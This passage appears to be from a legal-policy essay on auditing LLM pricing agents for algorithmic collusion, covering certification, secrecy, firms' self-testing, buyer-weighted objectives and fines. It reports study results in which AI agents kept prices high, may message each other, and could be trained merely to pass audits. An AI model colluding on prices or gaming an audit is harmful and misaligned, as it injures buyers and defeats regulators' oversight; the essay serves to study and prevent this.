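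Written prohibitions also have unpredictable effects. In *Institutional AI*, the prohibition raised the average score for two GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. In the fragility study, however, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the same model's prices almost to cost. An auditor should therefore give an owner little credit for such an instruction until its effect has been tested.

According to *Institutional AI*, deterring collusion requires that the probability of a sanction times its cost be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the duopoly example, charging 6 instead of 4 earns each seller an extra 4 a round, so a one-in-four chance of a fine of 16 would cancel the gain. Both simulated regulators could calculate the competitive outcome exactly, which real regulators cannot do. A real authority would also need a new statute before it could fine sellers that had made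 no agreement.

### Who should run the audit, and when?

A regulator could require a test before a seller deploys an agent. This would protect buyers earliest, but the regulator cannot know which rivals the agent will meet, and testing every pair of agents would be slow. Twenty agents make 210 pairs, counting each agent with its own copy, and one more agent adds 21. In the fragility study, one run of 1,000 rounds took two to three days. A regulator could instead use a standard panel of rivals and keep its membership secret, so that nobody could train an agent merely to pass. It should probably limit the requirement to markets with few sellers, where coordination is most likely. The federal bill's audits would come later, when an enforcer already had concerns.

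Courts examine software only after someone sues. In *Mach*, the California case about Yardi, the source code largely resolved the dispute because the main question was whose data the program used. An expert could not tell from code how a language model reacts to a price cut, and would have to run the agent. The developer may have withdrawn the model by then, which is a good reason to require sellers to keep old instructions, notes and logs, and developers to keep old versions available for testing.

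Vendors could have their agents certified once for many clients. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* supports requiring certification. But a certificate would have to specify the model version and instructions, because changing either can change the price. In the fragility study, two agents told to consider only current profit charged 1.47 when they ran on DeepSeek-R1 but 1.05 on GPT-5-mini. If certificates were renewed yearly, a model updated a week after the test would go untested for most of a year, so the vendor should retest whenever it changes the model or a client changes the instructions. Retesting would still miss some changes, such as a rival replacing its own agent.

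Trade secrecy is a manageable problem if the auditor only has to run the agent, because a vendor can offer access without disclosing its code or the model's internal numbers. However, results obtained through such access are noisier. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of a market on their own servers, the models gave the same answer in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. Through OpenAI's interface, the figure was only 23 to 45 per cent, so an auditor would need more runs to detect the same reaction.

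Secrecy between competitors needs more care. If two sellers tested their agents against each other, each would learn how the other responds to a price cut, which could help them coordinate. The LivCor judgment treats a landlord's software settings as competitively sensitive. A neutral auditor should run any such test and tell each seller only about its own agent. A public certificate should not describe how the agent reacts, because that could deter rivals from undercutting.

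Firms are best placed to test their own agents, since they already have the instructions and logs, but the test may create evidence against them. If a compliance team finds that an agent makes every price cut unprofitable and the firm keeps using it, the firm is probably no worse off under Section 1, because knowing that prices will stay high is not an agreement. Under Section 5, however, the team's report could help prove why the firm kept a particular setting. If the test uncovered messages between agents, the firm could no longer claim not to know about them. American privilege rules may protect a test that lawyers commission, but not the underlying instructions and logs.

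A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the firm not to test. Legislators could remove the incentive not to test by giving firms a short period to fix any problems their own tests find, during which nobody could use the results against them. The protection should not cover deliberate price fixing, and it should end if the firm leaves the agent unchanged.

### Giving weight to buyers

Instead of checking an objective, a regulator could try to change it. The social alignment that Korinek and Balwit describe would count buyers' welfare as well as the owner's profit. Suppose each agent in the duopoly example maximises its owner's profit plus a quarter of the buyers' surplus, which is what the goods are worth to buyers beyond what they pay. If both sellers charge p, a small rise in the common price changes each agent's objective at the rate

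(12 − 2p) − ½ × (12 − p)

The first bracket is the change in profit, and the rest is the weighted loss to buyers. The two cancel out at a price of 4, so the agents would have no reason to coordinate on a higher price. If they looked only one round ahead, they would charge about 3.27.

This protects buyers well, but owners would earn less. Each would earn 36 a round at a price of 6, compared with 32 at a price of 4 and about 28.6 at 3.27. An owner that made the change alone, against a rival that maximised one round's profit, would charge about 3.40 and earn 30.8, less than the 32 it would earn if both competed. Few owners would make the change voluntarily, except perhaps public bodies or businesses that value their customers' goodwill.

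A legal requirement would have to bind every seller, and somebody would have to choose the weight. Prices would stay high if it were too low, and sellers might not recover their fixed costs if it were too high. The agent would also need a good estimate of demand to calculate buyers' surplus. The regulator would in effect be setting prices, which brings back much of Turner's objection.

An owner could also undo the change with one instruction, such as a minimum price of 6. Training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. The moral agents that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned charged less than their formula implied, and nobody has established why. So an auditor would still have to test what the agent does.

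Penalties on the owner are more practical because the agent can still act in the owner's interest. If the expected fines for a high price exceed what it earns the owner, an agent that maximises profit after fines has a reason to lower the price.
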